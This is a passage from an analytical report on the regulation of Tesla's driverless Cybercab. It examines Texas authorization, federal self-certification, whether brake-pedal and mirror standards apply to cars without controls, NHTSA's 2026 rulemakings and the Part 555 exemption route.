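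Tesla is still at an early stage of this process. It has registered more than 220 test drivers and about 100 vehicles with the California DMV for testing with a driver, according to Business Insider's *Tesla has registered more than 1,000 new vehicles for its 'Robotaxi' fleet*. The 1,000 vehicles in the title belong to the supervised Bay Area service. Tesla has not registered that service as autonomous, and Insurance Journal reported in late May 2026 that Tesla still lacked the approvals for autonomous rides. Tesla was therefore not allowed to offer driverless rides in California when it told Texas that its cars needed no driver.

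A company may put off applying in California for many reasons, including the reporting work and the appeal of a state that requires less, so this does not prove that Tesla's software would fail California's process. But the Texas authorization is weaker evidence than a California deployment permit would be. A California permit would show that Tesla had been through earlier stages and that officials had examined its application before the public rode in the cars. The Texas authorization shows only that Tesla signed the required statements, accepted responsibility for traffic tickets and filed a plan for emergency crews. Waymo, which carries passengers without drivers in California, appears on the Texas list on the same terms as Tesla.

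### The dispute over a light system

Texas officials deliberately kept the application short. Gunnels (2025) reviewed the rules for the governor's office in *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30* and observed that application requirements can keep companies out of a market. Gunnels noted that TxDMV had compared its other licensing programs to avoid asking for unnecessary information, and considered a signature a minimal burden. Lyft and the self-driving truck companies Torc and Stack AV supported the rules, as did two trade groups, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. The Alliance still wanted ten business days instead of five calendar days to answer the department's requests for documents. The department refused, writing that a responsible operator of a safe vehicle should find it easy to certify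 such basic information.

Speed matters more if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, because delay then leads to more injuries. At a February hearing, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said they are safer and urged Congress to create more guardrails for them, ABC13 reported. Cruz was discussing federal law, but the argument also applies to Texas. It is weaker there because the state admits companies one at a time. Good safety results from one company's cars are poor evidence about another's, especially when their sensors and software differ, and Texas does not ask applicants for their own results.

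Supporters have a stronger case on responsibility. The legislature made the driving system the legal operator of the vehicle and directed any citation to the authorization holder, so police do not have to work out who was in control. The act also gave Texas its first public list of operators and its first power to remove them. That power is a limited substitute for a test, because the department normally has to learn of a problem from somebody else, find a risk of serious injury, and wait for the company to correct it.

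The main objection is that the public rides in the cars before anyone outside the company has tested them. One member of the public asked TxDMV to make automated vehicles pass a driving test, as human drivers do. Dallas wanted "robust safety documentation" and stronger safeguards for quick suspension. A poll reported in June found that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*).

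The department answered that the legislature had not given it the power to require a driving test or a crash history. It did not argue that either would be useless. Austin and Dallas cannot impose such requirements either, because the act bars local governments from regulating automated vehicles.

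## How federal self-certification works

Texas accepts Tesla's word that the Cybercab complies with the federal safety standards. Federal law also relies on the manufacturer's word, but provides for recalls and penalties if a car doesn't comply. The manufacturer decides whether its car meets the standards and puts it on the road without waiting for approval, so any government check comes afterwards.

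### The ban and the certificate

The system dates from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). Under section 30112 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, nobody may manufacture a vehicle for sale, sell it, import it or introduce it into interstate commerce unless it complies with the applicable standards in effect when it was built and a certification covers it. These conditions are separate, so if NHTSA found that the Cybercab violated a standard, Tesla's certificate would not make the car legal.

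The ban covers more than sales. The words "introduce" and "interstate commerce" can cover a company that keeps its cars, as Tesla did when it ran Cybercabs in its own service for about two months before it opened orders to buyers.

Under an exception for testing, a manufacturer may put noncompliant cars on the road solely to test or evaluate them if it had distributed certified cars in the United States before 4 December 2015 and agrees not to sell the test cars afterwards. Tesla probably qualifies because it had been selling its Model S sedan for three years by then. The Cybercabs that drove around Austin without steering wheels in June 2026 may not have needed a certificate. Commercial rides go beyond testing, so Tesla needed either a certificate or an exemption for those.

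Section 30115 of the U.S. Code, *Certification of compliance* (2020), requires manufacturers to certify compliance. A manufacturer may not issue a certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. A company cannot protect itself by avoiding tests that might go badly, because it is judged by what a careful company would have learned. But the section does not specify any test or require the manufacturer to send its evidence to NHTSA.

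Section 30112 also makes reasonable care a defense. The ban does not apply to a person who can show that, despite taking reasonable care, they had no reason to know that a vehicle was noncompliant. This exception does not cover the duty to recall the vehicle, which comes from other sections, so a careful company that makes an honest mistake still has to correct it.

Reasonable care is harder to define for a legal judgment than for a measurement. Engineers can measure a stopping distance, but whether a mirror standard applies to a car with no driver is a question of law, and a careful company could get it wrong. NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab is partly about such legal judgments.

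### The label

A manufacturer certifies a car by attaching a label, which NHTSA (2012) said in a rule "constitutes the manufacturer's certification". Under Part 567 of the federal vehicle regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Certification*, 2010), the manufacturer must rivet or otherwise attach the label so that nobody can remove it without destroying or defacing it. The label normally goes on the door pillar or door edge next to the driver's seat. If none of the permitted places is practicable, the manufacturer must send NHTSA drawings or photographs of another location for approval, even though the car itself needs no advance approval from the agency.

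The label helps buyers work out which standards apply to their vehicle, but it doesn't include test results or the manufacturer's reasons for considering a standard inapplicable. A company that alters a certified car before its first sale may have to add a second label. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the company names itself on that label and states that the car conforms to all applicable standards "as altered". The rule makes an exception for readily attachable parts such as mirrors and wheels.

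### How NHTSA checks

NHTSA publishes laboratory procedures for its own tests of compliance with its standards. In a procedure for an older brake standard, NHTSA describes these procedures as guidelines for the contractor laboratories that collect its compliance data. A manufacturer can rely on other tests, calculations or computer simulations, but it then risks its car failing when NHTSA tests it.

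The agency can buy cars and have them tested. The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023) also allows it to inspect, investigate and demand records, and allows the government to seek civil penalties. Outsiders can petition for enforcement. The act protects employees who report safety problems and offers incentives to whistleblowers, which is useful because the company keeps the evidence for its certificate in its own files.

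But regulators investigate only the certifications they believe might violate federal rules, according to *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026). NHTSA may therefore never have examined a certification that it has not challenged.

### An example: stopping distance

Brakes provide a simple example of how the parts of the system fit together. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* (2011) requires a passenger car with cold brakes to stop from 100 km/h (62 mph) within 70 meters. This limit matches the formula that the standard uses for slower test speeds, where *V* is the speed in km/h and *S* is the distance in meters:

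*S* ≤ 0.10*V* + 0.0060*V*²

At 100 km/h the two terms are 10 and 60 meters. The first is the distance the car travels in 0.36 seconds at its initial speed, which allows time for the brakes to take hold. The second is the distance it then needs to stop at a steady deceleration of about 6.4 meters per second squared, or two-thirds of the acceleration of gravity.

Suppose a carmaker measures stopping distances of 64 to 67 meters on its prototypes and calculates that normal variation in tires and brake parts will add no more than 2 meters. It then attaches the labels and starts selling the car without NHTSA having seen any of these results.

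A year later NHTSA buys one of the cars and sends it to a laboratory, which follows NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 135* (2005) and measures a stopping distance of 73 meters. NHTSA asks the company for its records, and the company can argue that the laboratory made a mistake or that the car had been damaged. If it has no good answer, it must notify the owners and provide a remedy, such as free repairs, and it may not sell its remaining stock until those cars comply. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall.

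Reasonable care matters in deciding whether the company also faces a penalty. If a supplier had changed the brake pads without telling the company, it might have a defense. Its defense would be much weaker if it had never tested or analyzed the brakes, and it would have no defense if its own engineers had measured 72 meters before it attached the labels. The company would have to recall the cars in all three cases.

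The requirement in this example concerns braking performance, but the test also involves a driver pressing a pedal. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing the pedal requirement for automated cars without manual controls while keeping the required stopping distances, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

### Type approval in Europe

The European Union uses type approval, in which a national authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. The manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles to the authority, and a designated technical service carries out or witnesses tests. After approval, the manufacturer declares that each car it builds matches the approved type, and the authority checks production. Under such a system, an official would have had to decide, before the Cybercab entered service, whether it could do without pedals. In the United States, NHTSA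 opened its audit only after commercial rides had begun.

In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, said the US regulatory system adapts to new technologies and named self-certification among its strengths. The industry has an interest in avoiding a wait for approval, but its argument is reasonable for familiar equipment, where a company can check its design against a known limit and NHTSA can check it later. The argument is weaker for a design with no predecessor, because the public is using the car while the government works out whether it complies.

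Self-certification also limits the kind of rule that NHTSA can write, because a company can only certify its car honestly if it can find out beforehand whether the car would pass. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, a July 2026 speech, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said that federal law requires objective standards and does not allow the subjective ones found in Europe. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) likewise says that test procedures must be objective and let the manufacturer make sure that its vehicle meets the standard.

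The international rules for driverless cars that countries adopted through the United Nations on 24 June 2026 show the difficulty. They require a manufacturer to have a system for managing safety and a "safety case", an argument, supported by evidence, that its automated driving system is safe. A European official can judge whether that argument is convincing, but an American manufacturer cannot certify that NHTSA would be convinced. The United States voted for the rules, and NHTSA described them as a global roadmap for the industry. In the same week, Morrison called them a starting point that was "not nearly robust enough for US regulations". Both descriptions can be right if the rules are a good guide for a careful company but lack the clear pass-or-fail criteria that self-certification needs.

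### What the certificate leaves out

NHTSA designed its standards mainly around human-driven vehicles, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted. The federal government therefore traditionally regulated the car, while the states tested and licensed the driver. In comments on the United Nations rules, Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out that an automated driving system (ADS) takes on the driver's role while it is engaged. Federal standards still do not test how an ADS drives, even though it is part of the car.

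NHTSA acknowledged this in July 2026, when it exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards. All eight, listed in NHTSA's official summary (2026), concern equipment or occupant protection. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* quotes the agency as writing that "there are no performance requirements" for an ADS that replaces a human driver. The agency added that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety performance when deciding on an exemption.

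A valid federal certificate is therefore no evidence of how well a car drives itself. A Cybercab with brakes that can stop it in 60 meters would meet the stopping-distance requirement even if its software failed to brake for a pedestrian stepping into the road. Some standards do involve software, such as the one on electronic stability control, but they test a specific function of the vehicle rather than the driving decisions made by a person or software.

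Texas did not fill this gap, so neither certification required Tesla to show an official how the Cybercab drives.

Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora, told Axios that this helps Tesla. Critics have questioned the company's reliance on cameras alone, but Grant argued that the ADS's performance is not central to meeting the standards, and that NHTSA had now put this on record. Grant is right that nobody can challenge the Cybercab's certificate just by showing that its software drives badly. But NHTSA was describing existing law, so its statement gave Tesla clarity more than a new advantage. The statement also left open whether the car's equipment meets the standards, and five weeks later NHTSA opened its audit on that question.

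Morrison told Reuters, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), that Zoox's vehicle outperformed a compliant one, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure its driving system would operate appropriately. The agency could attach reporting conditions to the exemption for that purpose. A company that certifies full compliance must still report crashes but accepts no such conditions, so NHTSA can know less about how that company's cars drive than about how an exempted car drives.

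Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected that the government seems to favor mass deployment when there is "no evidence yet" that automated vehicles are safe. This is a very broad claim to make about every company. The objection is stronger as a legal point, because no federal standard requires a company to produce such evidence before it launches a service. The usual reply, that delay also leads to deaths, depends on how well a particular system drives, which the certificate does not address.

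### Recalls for driving software

A car can comply with every standard and still be defective. The Safety Act requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects as well as noncompliant ones, and those defects can be in software. In July 2026, for example, Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles because of how they handled heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The act also bans the sale of a new vehicle with a defect already covered by a recall notice or order.

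NHTSA finds many of these problems through crash reports. Its 2021 standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Before the order, NHTSA says, it learned of such crashes haphazardly from the press, the police or the companies. From mid-June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Its contacts with companies about such reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

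NHTSA has several open investigations into Tesla's driving software. One concerns crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, including a crash that killed a pedestrian, Condon reported. Another concerns Tesla's apparent failure to report crashes promptly, which is serious because the agency relies on crash reports to spot defects.

Defects in driving software are harder to establish than the brake failure in the example, where NHTSA only had to compare 73 meters with 70. No standard specifies how often an ADS may misread a signal or hesitate in an intersection, so the agency has to show that the behavior poses an unreasonable risk. It also usually needs incidents to investigate, and by then people may already have been hurt. The power to order recalls is still important for a fleet like Tesla's, because one software fault could affect every car and one update could fix it.

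### The first standards for driving

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would begin writing performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to become one or more new Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. In July it added a three-year, $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, which is linked to the publisher of the automation levels. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* presents the project as a step toward a single national standard that would replace differing local rules.

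The first task is to define the competencies a driving system needs and ways to measure each one. Morrison wants these within a year to support near-term rules, and has invited companies to help develop tests at NHTSA's research center in Ohio. The consortium may also look for repeatable ways to measure good driving in ordinary traffic, and for warning signs that predict crashes. Data from Zoox should also help, since NHTSA imposed reporting conditions on the company partly to inform a national standard, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's analysis, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

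Such tests will be difficult to write. Braking from a fixed speed is easy to repeat, but traffic varies endlessly, and a company could tune its software to pass a short list of published scenarios without making it much better in others. Changing the test each time would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for a manufacturer to know in advance that its car would pass.

A new standard would also not cover Cybercabs built before it took effect, because the ban in section 30112 applies only to vehicles built on or after that date. If Tesla ran its Texas line at the capacity it listed in July 2026, it would build about 375,000 Cybercabs during the three years of the project. Tesla could send those cars the software it certifies for newer ones, but the standard would not require it to. For the older cars, NHTSA would still have to rely on its power over defects.

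## Whether the federal standards apply to a car without controls

Tesla certifies only that the car meets the applicable federal safety standards, so whether the certification is true depends on which standards apply to a car with no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. None of the standards (49 CFR Part 571) requires a steering wheel as such. But Standard No. 135 requires a foot control for the brakes and No. 111 requires mirrors, and neither makes an exception for a car that drives itself.

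### The foot control

The brake standard, No. 135, has the plainest wording. As of August 2026, paragraph S5.3.1 in the Code of Federal Regulations begins: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Service brakes are the ones that slow a moving car. The parking brake must have a separate control, operated by hand or foot.

The foot-control paragraph does not mention a driver and states no condition. The next paragraph begins "For vehicles equipped with ABS", which excludes cars without anti-lock brakes. Elsewhere the standard limits some requirements to electric vehicles with regenerative braking and others to vehicles with hydraulic brakes. The drafters knew how to exclude cars that lacked a particular part, but they did not exclude cars without a foot control.

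The stopping-distance test also depends on the brake control, because the standard measures distance from the point where force is applied to it. Unless Tesla fitted a temporary pedal for the test, it must have chosen another starting point, such as the moment when the software sends a braking command. At 100 km/h, starting the measurement a tenth of a second later shortens the measured distance by almost 3 meters, and the limit is 70 meters.

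No. 135 also requires a brake warning indicator "in front of and in clear view of the driver". This wording gives Tesla more room for interpretation, since it is unclear how the requirement applies to a car that nobody is driving.

### Mirrors and the rear view

Under eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, the online version of the code, every passenger car must have "an inside rearview mirror of unit magnification", meaning a flat one, and a flat outside mirror on the driver's side. It needs a mirror on the passenger's side only if the inside mirror gives too narrow a view.

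The standard also requires a rearview image, which in practice means a backup camera and a screen. The image must appear within two seconds after the car starts to back up, and the definition describes it as provided "to the vehicle operator". The Cybercab has a large touchscreen that could show such an image, but a passenger who cannot steer may not count as an operator.

The rear-visibility standard covers passenger cars regardless of who or what drives them. Tesla could point to the standard's stated purpose, which is to reduce deaths and injuries that happen when a driver lacks a clear view to the rear, but a separate clause sets the scope.

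### The steering wheel

Federal standard No. 203 limits how badly the steering column can injure a driver in a crash. According to the text published by the compliance company J. J. Keller (2024), the standard does not apply to "vehicles without a steering control". That exception would be pointless if another standard required every car to have a steering wheel.

Two other standards rely on a steering wheel indirectly. No. 108, on lamps, requires the turn signal unit on each passenger car to be "self-canceling by steering wheel rotation", as NHTSA quoted it in an interpretation letter. A person must also be able to cancel the signal by hand. Tesla's best argument is that the "turn signal operating unit" is the stalk a driver pushes, so a car whose software switches the signals has no such unit. The phrase "each passenger car" counts against this because it suggests that every car has one.

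No. 126 covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. In the test, a machine turns the steering wheel through a set pattern at about 50 mph, and instruments record how quickly the car stops rotating afterward. The standard specifies the inputs as steering wheel angles, although Tesla could send equivalent commands to the Cybercab's front wheels, and the car might do very well. According to the federal rulemaking agenda of July 2026, No. 126 "assumes the presence of a human driver using a steering wheel", as the law firm Sidley noted in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

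### Windshields, displays and crash protection

Standards Nos. 103 and 104 require passenger cars to have a windshield defrosting and defogging system, powered wipers and a washer. In March 2026 NHTSA wrote that both standards assume a person needs a clear view through the windshield to drive safely. They may matter little to the Cybercab, because NHTSA's examples of what the car lacks are pedals, a steering wheel and mirrors, and don't include wipers or a defroster.

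A few requirements concern information for the driver. No. 102 requires a display of the selected gear in the driver's view, and No. 110 covers the placard that gives tire pressures and load limits. *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a car without manual controls has no "driver's side" for the placard. This is easy to solve in practice, since Tesla already chose a "driver's" side of the Cybercab for its certification label.

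NHTSA has already adapted the rules in one area, crash protection under No. 208. The standard used to assume that one person in the front row sat behind a steering wheel. According to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, a 2020 proposal applied the front passenger's requirements to that seat when there is no wheel. The proposal led to a final rule in 2022. Tesla must therefore protect both people in a Cybercab as front passengers, including the one in the left-hand seat.

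| Part | Standard and decisive words | Exception for a car without it? | Change, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | No. 135: "by means of a foot control" | No | Proposed in June |
| Brake warning for a driver | No. 135: "in clear view of the driver" | No, but it refers to a driver | Proposed in June: show it to every seat |
| Inside and driver's-side mirrors | No. 111: "Each passenger car shall have" | No | Announced in July |
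| Steering wheel, for turn signals | No. 108: "self-canceling by steering wheel rotation" | No | Proposed in October |
| Steering wheel, for the skid test | No. 126: inputs given as steering wheel angles | No | Announced in July |
| Steering column, in a crash | No. 203: not for "vehicles without a steering control" | Yes | None needed |
| Driver's crash protection | No. 208: passenger requirements apply if there is no wheel | Yes, since 2022 | Sun visors and labels only, announced in July |
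| Defroster, wipers and washer | Nos. 103 and 104: passenger cars must have them | No | Proposed in March |
| Gear display | No. 102: in view of the driver | No, but it refers to a driver | Proposed in March |

### The argument for certification

Tesla has maintained that the Cybercab meets the existing standards without an exemption, according to Alvarez (2026) in *NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles*, but it has not published its legal reasoning. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, has spoken about the matter more than anyone else at the company but has revealed little. On the July 2026 earnings call, he described "a great relationship" with NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, and said Tesla had been "open and honest" with the agency about the car for years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of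 chicken*. Those remarks suggest confidence but don't explain how Tesla interprets S5.3.1. When someone asked on X whether the annual cap of 2,500 exempted vehicles would apply to the Cybercab, Moravy replied "No", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026).

NHTSA's questions are more informative. The agency wants to know how far the certification depended on decisions that "certain FMVSS are inapplicable to the Cybercab", in a passage quoted by Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026). Gear Live itself describes Tesla's view as being that a rule about a brake pedal cannot bind a car that has none, though it quotes nobody at Tesla. Put together, these remarks suggest an argument along the following lines:

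1. A manufacturer certifies its car only to the standards that apply to it.
2. A rule about a driver's control presupposes a driver.
3. The Cybercab has no driver.
4. Therefore the rule does not apply to the Cybercab, and Tesla can truthfully certify the car without the control.

This is a reconstruction, and Tesla may have relied on something else. NHTSA has also asked about temporary controls, which would support a different argument, that the car had a foot control when Tesla certified it. Tesla might also have used different arguments for different standards.

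Another explanation, from Tesla North, is that Tesla designed the car to meet "updated" standards for purpose-built autonomous vehicles. This holds for crash protection, where the update was already in force, but not for the missing brake pedal, because the requirement for a foot-operated brake had not changed.

### Applicable standards and applicable paragraphs

A manufacturer has to certify only that its cars meet the safety standards that apply to them. NHTSA wrote in an old interpretation letter about mirrors that each manufacturer must certify that its products meet "all applicable safety standards", and the statute has the same limit.

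Each federal standard specifies the types of vehicle it applies to. Standard No. 135 covers passenger cars built since September 2000, and No. 111 covers passenger cars, trucks, buses and several other types. Federal rules define a passenger car mainly by how many people it carries, and the definition does not depend on the car's controls. The two-seat Cybercab meets this definition, so both standards apply to it.

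Tesla would have to make the narrower claim that a standard can apply to a car even if one of the standard's paragraphs does not. For example, a car without anti-lock brakes cannot violate the paragraph on anti-lock brakes. But the text of that paragraph limits it to cars that have them, whereas Tesla would be asking NHTSA to read an unwritten condition into S5.3.1.

### Whether a rule about a control presupposes a driver

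The second premise is historically plausible. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the drafters of No. 135 assumed each vehicle would have a human driver. It remains open whether that assumption is also a condition for applying the standard.

The foot-control rule requires a part without specifying who will use it. It is like a health code that requires every restaurant kitchen to have a sink for washing hands, written on the assumption that people would do the cooking. A restaurant that replaces its cooks with machines and has no sink has a good case for changing the code, but until the code changes, its kitchen is missing a required part.

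Tesla's argument is stronger where the rule mentions a driver. If a warning must be in clear view of the driver and there is no driver, one can reasonably say that the rule does not apply. The same is true of the gear display. However, these are minor items, and the argument is weaker for the brake pedal and the mirrors.

It also matters whether the control serves only a driver. In August 2026 AAMVA (2026), the association of American and Canadian motor vehicle administrators, told NHTSA that it should keep requiring manual brake controls because first responders use them to handle vehicles safely in emergencies. NHTSA disagrees that a pedal is needed, but if the administrators are even partly right, the rule still has some purpose in a car that nobody drives.

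The plan for No. 111 raises a similar problem. According to the July agenda, NHTSA intends to set "functional requirements" for how cars without human drivers detect test cylinders placed behind the vehicle. A child behind a reversing car is in the same danger whether a person or software is driving. A Cybercab may not need a mirror, but it still needs to detect what is behind it, so the lack of a driver doesn't show that the whole standard is unnecessary.

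### Whether the Cybercab has a driver

NHTSA considered the third premise after Google asked in late 2015 how several standards would apply to a car it was developing without a steering wheel or pedals. The regulations then defined a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control system. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that no occupant of Google's car could drive it, so it was more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". In Google's design, that was the self-driving system.

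On this view, the Cybercab's driver is its software. Texas law also makes the driving system the vehicle's operator, but a state's definition does not control a federal one.

NHTSA's letter to Google helps Tesla with some requirements and hurts it with others. If software is the driver, a brake warning that reaches the software may count as reaching the driver. Tesla would then claim to comply with the rule, a stronger position than claiming that the rule doesn't apply. But it would have to show compliance, and NHTSA said the next question was whether and how a company could certify a self-driving system to a standard written for human drivers.

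In its letter to Google, NHTSA declined to treat software that works the brakes directly as satisfying S5.3.1, which requires a foot control. The agency indicated that Google would need a rule change or an exemption. A foot control is a physical part, so a car without one still lacks it even if the software counts as the driver.

Tesla could instead argue that the rule presupposes a *human* driver, which the Cybercab plainly lacks. This avoids the dispute over the word "driver" and is probably the best version of the argument, since software cannot use a foot control. But Google's car also lacked a human driver, and NHTSA still considered the requirement binding. NHTSA's letter to Google is not final, because it answered one company about one design and an agency can change its interpretation if it gives reasons. Tesla would still need NHTSA to make that change, or a court to overrule the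 agency.

### Whether proposing a repeal concedes that the rule binds

On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to limit the foot-control requirement to vehicles that have manual driving controls. Taken at face value, this is a problem for Tesla, because it implies that the existing requirement also applies to cars without pedals.

Much of what NHTSA has written supports that inference. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA says the change would "eliminate the mandate" for manual brake pedals, and that once the updates are complete, exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary". In its March proposal on gear displays, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), the agency predicts that without the change companies would seek exemptions instead of fitting the display. Companies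 would need exemptions only if the standards applied to their vehicles. Sidley likewise advised its clients that No. 135 continues to apply until a final rule takes effect.

The best reply is that agencies also amend rules to remove doubt, and an amendment made for that reason shows only that the rule was unclear. AASHTO Journal reported that NHTSA presented its 2020 proposal on crash protection as partly a matter of "clarifying ambiguities". Later that year, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* described the difficulty of determining which existing requirements are relevant to the safety needs of vehicles without manual controls. The agency also ran a research project on how 81 standards apply to new designs, which its *Notice and Request for Comment* summarizes. NHTSA's abstract of its brake proposal also mentions clarifying definitions and test procedures.

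A proposal also has no legal force. If Tesla and NHTSA went to court, the judges would interpret the existing text. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), they would defer to NHTSA's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation were genuinely ambiguous.

This reply shows that the June proposal does not settle the matter, but it does much less to show that Tesla is right. Where the text is ambiguous, as when it requires a warning in view of the driver and the car has no driver, the proposal may well be a clarification. "Foot control" is not ambiguous in that way, and a court that found the words clear would not need NHTSA's opinion. The agency's 2020 remark does not change this, because deciding which requirements are relevant to safety is different from deciding which ones are in force.

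The size of the 2022 rule is also awkward for Tesla. The rule changed 13 standards and contained more than 15,000 words of new regulatory text, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. Some of that text would have been needed anyway to explain how to test a car with unusual seats, but much of it would have been unnecessary if rules about drivers did not apply to cars without them.

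Tesla also has a safety argument, which is that a passenger could press a brake pedal by accident and interfere with the driving system. *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this danger. It seems perverse for a safety law to require a hazard, and NHTSA evidently finds this a persuasive reason to change the rule. It is a weaker reason to ignore the rule before it changes, because the law already allows exemptions for good designs that do not fit old standards.

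If the production Cybercab has neither a foot control nor mirrors, the case that it violates at least No. 135 and No. 111 is stronger, based on their wording, than the case that it complies. The reading of the rules in the public record would be sensible policy, but the text does not support it. Tesla could have a better argument in its confidential reply to NHTSA than the one reconstructed here.

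### Where the rulemakings stand

Sidley counted eight rulemakings in the July agenda, covering ten standards. A list that NHTSA published the same month also includes Standard No. 101, on controls and displays, which would bring the total to nine rulemakings.

By late October 2026 NHTSA had published or announced the text of five of the eight:

- No. 102, the gear display, in March.
- Nos. 103 and 104, the windshield systems, also in March.
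- No. 110, the tire placard, in April.
- No. 135, the brakes, in June. NHTSA (2026) later extended the period for comments by 30 days, to 26 August.
- No. 108, the lamps, in late October.

The other three, on mirrors, stability control and sun visors, were still only planned. None of the eight was known to have produced a final rule by early December. NHTSA issued 14 final rules on 3 June, but they belong to a separate effort to remove obsolete text, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

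The brake proposal would remove the pedal and require on-board systems to work the brakes, which rules out a car that can brake only on a signal from outside. The warning lamp would have to be visible from every seat. Stopping distances would stay the same, measured from the moment the electronic command goes out. The parking brake would no longer have to be a friction brake, but it would still have to hold the car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes by mechanical means alone.

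Some of this will be hard to test. Laboratories normally measure how hard a foot presses the brake pedal. Writing for Automotive Testing Technology International, the compliance specialist Ganesh Shete pointed out that the industry has no agreed electronic equivalent of a panic stop, so NHTSA would rely on each manufacturer's specification. Shete also noted that when hot brakes lose grip, a driving system can automatically apply more pressure to keep the same deceleration, and that the proposal does not settle whether testers should switch off this compensation to test the hardware alone.

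NHTSA also declined to say how a passenger should be able to stop a driverless car, or how the car should respond. For now, it would rely on its authority over defects. The Cybercab's emergency door lever would therefore have no standard to meet. AAMVA objected that NHTSA's approach creates ambiguity in an emergency, and asked it to settle the question before dropping the requirement for manual controls.

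The October proposal on lamps drew more attention for its cyan lights than for its changes to manual controls. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, reported that it would allow but not require manufacturers to fit cyan lights that show when a car is driving itself. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, reported that it would also remove manual controls that NHTSA considers unnecessary. These presumably include the turn signal that cancels when the wheel turns. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, saw the package as tailored to Tesla, but Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel either. Comments were due 30 days after formal publication, so a final rule was unlikely before 2027.

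If all five proposals became final as written, they would address the Cybercab's missing brake pedal and probably the turn signal problem. They would not address the mirror requirement, and the stability test would still require a steering wheel. Changing either depends on rules that NHTSA has yet to propose. The planned rule on rear visibility would probably replace the mirror requirement with a test of what the car can detect, which the Cybercab would have to pass.

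The exceptions also depend on how NHTSA defined "manually operated driving controls" in 2022. These are controls "used by an occupant for real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of the car's steering or speed and positioned so that an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone does. NHTSA says a vehicle with such controls must meet every existing requirement even if it can drive itself. A Cybercab with a steering wheel for testing would therefore need mirrors and a foot brake before it could carry paying passengers. The hidden joystick on the touchscreen is harder to classify. It may not count as a driving control while riders cannot move the car with it, but if Tesla enabled it for someone in the cabin, the car might lose the exceptions its design depends on.

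The proposed changes to the windshield-system and gear-display requirements would not by themselves make the existing Cybercabs compliant. The windshield-system proposal would apply to vehicles built 180 days or more after the final rule, and NHTSA has asked whether the gear-display change could take effect sooner. A new brake rule would not by itself make the existing cars compliant either, because Tesla built them while No. 135 still required a foot control.

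## Exemption or certification: Zoox's route and the federal audit of Tesla

A manufacturer whose design conflicts with a federal standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations instead of waiting for the agency to change the standard. Zoox obtained one for its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had never applied for one as of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*.

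### What a Part 555 exemption allows

An exemption lets a company build and sell a limited number of vehicles that do not meet certain requirements. The vehicles must meet all other requirements, and their labels must list the standards NHTSA has waived.

Congress set out four grounds for an exemption in section 30113 of title 49, and an applicant needs one of them:

1. Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a company that has tried in good faith to comply.
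2. The exemption would make it easier to develop or road-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
3. The exemption would make it easier to develop or road-test a low-emission vehicle, without lowering safety unreasonably.
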